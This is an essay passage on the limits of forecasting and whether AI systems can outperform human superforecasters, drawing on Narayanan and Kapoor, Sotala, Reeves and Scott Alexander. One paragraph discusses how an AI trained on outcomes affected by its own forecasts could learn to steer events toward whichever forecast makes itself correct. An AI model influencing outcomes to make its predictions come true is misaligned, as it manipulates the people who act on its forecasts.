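Comparing the same people's forecasts in two fields is another way to separate the limits of forecasters from the limits of what can be predicted. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looks at people with good records of forecasting AI. In 2021 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years. His technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of his political and cultural forecasts did not.

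Nardo's explanation is that technical progress followed steady trends that anyone willing to extend a line on a graph could use, while politics has few such trends. The comparison suggests that accuracy depends on the subject as well as the forecaster. But someone who is good at reading graphs may know less about politics, so the comparison doesn't prove that politics is close to unpredictable.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

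Because people react to forecasts, a published forecast can alter the event it describes.

Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. Each point above 50% in the published forecast lowers the candidate's share by 0.4 of a point. If a pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 53%, and the forecast is wrong. But a pollster who knows how voters react can publish 53.6%, which will be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast that stays correct after publication exists whenever people's reaction changes smoothly with the number published.

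Yes-or-no decisions often break that condition. Suppose a president arrests suspected plotters whenever a trusted forecaster puts the chance of a coup at 50% or more, and the arrests cut that chance from 70% to 5%. Any forecast of 50% or more is then too high and any lower forecast is too low, so no public forecast can be right. A forecaster who says 90% probably saves the government, but gets an average Brier score of 0.77, about three times as bad as always answering 50%.

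Some events have more than one correct forecast. If a respected forecaster gives a bank a 2% chance of failing, depositors stay calm and the chance may in fact be 2%. If the forecaster says 95%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance may in fact be 95%. The forecaster can't choose between the two numbers on accuracy alone.

If people act on an AI's forecasts, and the AI is trained only for accuracy on outcomes that include the results of those actions, training could favor whichever forecast makes the outcome more certain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter makes the related point that a system that only answers questions can still influence events through its answers. Training on past events avoids the problem, because a forecast can't change what has already happened.

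Forecasts similarly lose their value in markets once traders act on them. If everyone knew that a share price would rise tomorrow, they would buy today until the price had risen. Only the movements nobody had foreseen would remain. Better forecasters therefore make the market harder to beat, and a market full of AI traders could look almost random to each of them.

### Are people already near the limit?

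In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already forecast politics about as well as anything can. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think machines will far outperform people at few real-world tasks. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation.

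They argue that in many other areas, such as forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests, much of the error is irreducible and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people who work in teams and have simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a number on "meaningfully", and they admit they don't know how much to allow for small human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Calibration could easily decide the matter, because most of GLM-4.5-Air's gain from training on past events came from drawing better probabilities from the same evidence. But a team can correct its calibration too, as the Good Judgment Project did with a formula when it combined its members' forecasts, so the fairest comparison for an AI is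 a team that does the same.

#### A limit need not be near the human level

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) answered an earlier version of this argument. Sotala accepted that chaos and complexity limit prediction but saw no reason to think people are close to the limit. How predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting once relied mostly on guesswork, and modern meteorology made it much more reliable, although the atmosphere had not changed.

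Sotala also pointed to Klein's finding that people imagining how a situation will develop can usually handle only about three causes and six steps. When asked whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production, one superforecaster weighed its financial reserves, its social spending and the falling demand for oil, and ended with "Feels no-ish, 80%." The answer was right, but the forecaster had not worked out how those factors would affect one another. Sotala thought a machine could model such interactions explicitly, with many more factors, and correct the model when it proved wrong.

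His evidence that more thought brings large gains is that superforecasters do better than other volunteers. That shows how far ordinary forecasters are below the limit, but it is much weaker evidence of how much better than superforecasters anyone could be.

Superforecasters clearly had room to improve when forecasting AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd found this rule after seeing the results, so it may not work next time, but the experts made their better forecasts in advance. The superforecasters' error was therefore partly reducible, at least on a technical subject,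 whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about politics.

#### How much room there might be

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, expects AI to become only slightly better at forecasting than the best people. In 2010, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting American football, baseball and cinema takings. In the newsletter's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves suggests that most things we want to forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather.

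Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example because leagues deliberately make it hard to predict. Salary caps and draft systems keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch if the result were obvious. In the sports data, markets score 0.04 better on the Brier scale than a forecaster who always answers 50%. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly about world affairs, professional forecasters score 0.13 better than the same baseline.

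Alexander then estimates how good a forecaster could become, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0 and perfect foresight 100. The best AI systems score about 30, professional forecasters about 35, and the best human team 40 to 50. He bases each estimate on the size of an improvement seen elsewhere. The last two columns apply to questions on which a prediction market says 50%. Alexander gives the average probability that the AI would put on the actual outcome. The Brier score follows from it, because for a well-calibrated forecaster that average is 1 minus twice the Brier score.

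| Size of the AI's lead over the best people | Score | Average probability on the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the lead of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| Same as the lead of the best human team over other superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Same as the lead of chess programs over grandmasters | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

Alexander calls some of the conversions napkin maths, and forecasting may not resemble any of the three cases. But even the highest estimate leaves most of the uncertainty in place, so a forecaster far above the human level would still often be surprised.

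#### The test

In July 2026 Alexander proposed watching whether AI scores flatten or keep rising once they reach the level of the best people. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had thought about Narayanan and Kapoor's claim longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two, and he later put the chance of a continued rise at about 70%.

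The results so far, including the Metaculus Cup win that the Hindustan Times reported in September, fit both possibilities, because both lines pass through the human level. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. Traders have so much money at stake on interest rates that there may be little room for anyone to forecast them better than the market does.

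A small lead would also take time to detect. Suppose the market says 50% on every question, and an AI correctly says 64% on half of them and 36% on the other half. On average, the AI gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.64² + 0.36², or 54%, which is the smallest improvement in the table. The AI would need about 180 such questions to have an even chance of a statistically clear lead. Professionals and bots shared 99 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, so a lead of that size could take several seasons to show.

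If AI systems' scores flatten near the human level, one explanation is that people had nearly reached the limit of what can be predicted. Another is that the systems learn from the same news and human writing as people, and inherit some of the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving the systems information that human forecasters don't have. If scores then rise, the systems had been limited by their information, not by how predictable the events were.

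Alexander thinks a plateau in AI forecasting would make Narayanan and Kapoor more credible about other skills too, such as research. Reeves disagrees, comparing forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game decided entirely by luck. A machine that can't beat people at Candy Land may still beat them at everything that takes skill. Reeves's objection is a good one, because a low ceiling in one field doesn't imply a low ceiling in others, and AI already plays chess far better than the best people.

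If scores keep rising, a lead of four percentage points would fit Reeves's expectation, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it too small to be meaningful. A lead of twelve would be hard to reconcile with their prediction. Their wider case for gradual change would still stand, because it depends mainly on how slowly organisations adopt new tools. A lead that large would also change step 2 of the argument, since it would mean that even the best human forecasters, and not only typical people, had been making errors that a better mind could avoid.

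### Acting instead of forecasting

People who can influence events have less need to predict them. Heninger explains how some people become very good at pinball even though nobody can predict a dozen bounces. These players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that brings it back, and keep it away from the disks.

Heninger nevertheless concluded that chaos limits how well any intelligence can play pinball. Commenters on LessWrong objected that the calculation shows a limit only on prediction. One pointed out that top players can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are tired. Another noted that speed, foresight and force can partly replace one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is also chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but control systems hold it in place by adjusting magnetic fields many times a second, with only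 a rough idea of what it will do next.

In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled someone who has to keep adjusting to a changing environment. They found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when the distant future is very uncertain and adjusting is costly, because the person can change course along the way.

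In chaotic systems, small pushes grow rapidly, just as small errors do, so an agent can have a large effect with a well-timed push. The agent must know the system well enough to choose the push, and it must keep watching, because errors start to grow again as soon as it stops. Others may also be pushing in the opposite direction.

When an event can't be predicted, it is often best to reduce its effects. Nobody can predict months ahead where a hurricane will land, but a government can stop subsidising houses on exposed coasts. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter suggests asking a very capable AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. If intelligence includes the ability to influence events as well as predict them, a low limit on forecasting does not imply that intelligence is similarly limited.

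*Limits of the Technological Singularity* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) might be only slightly better than people at planning for the future. But it also gives examples of how much a slight advantage can matter. A trader who can see five seconds further ahead than anyone else can dominate a market, and a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60% to 70% of games.

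Assad's allies could keep him in power without predicting every rebel offensive. For years, Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters helped him recover whenever the war went against him, and his rule looked stable to forecasters partly because of them. In late 2024 they helped much less, and his government fell.
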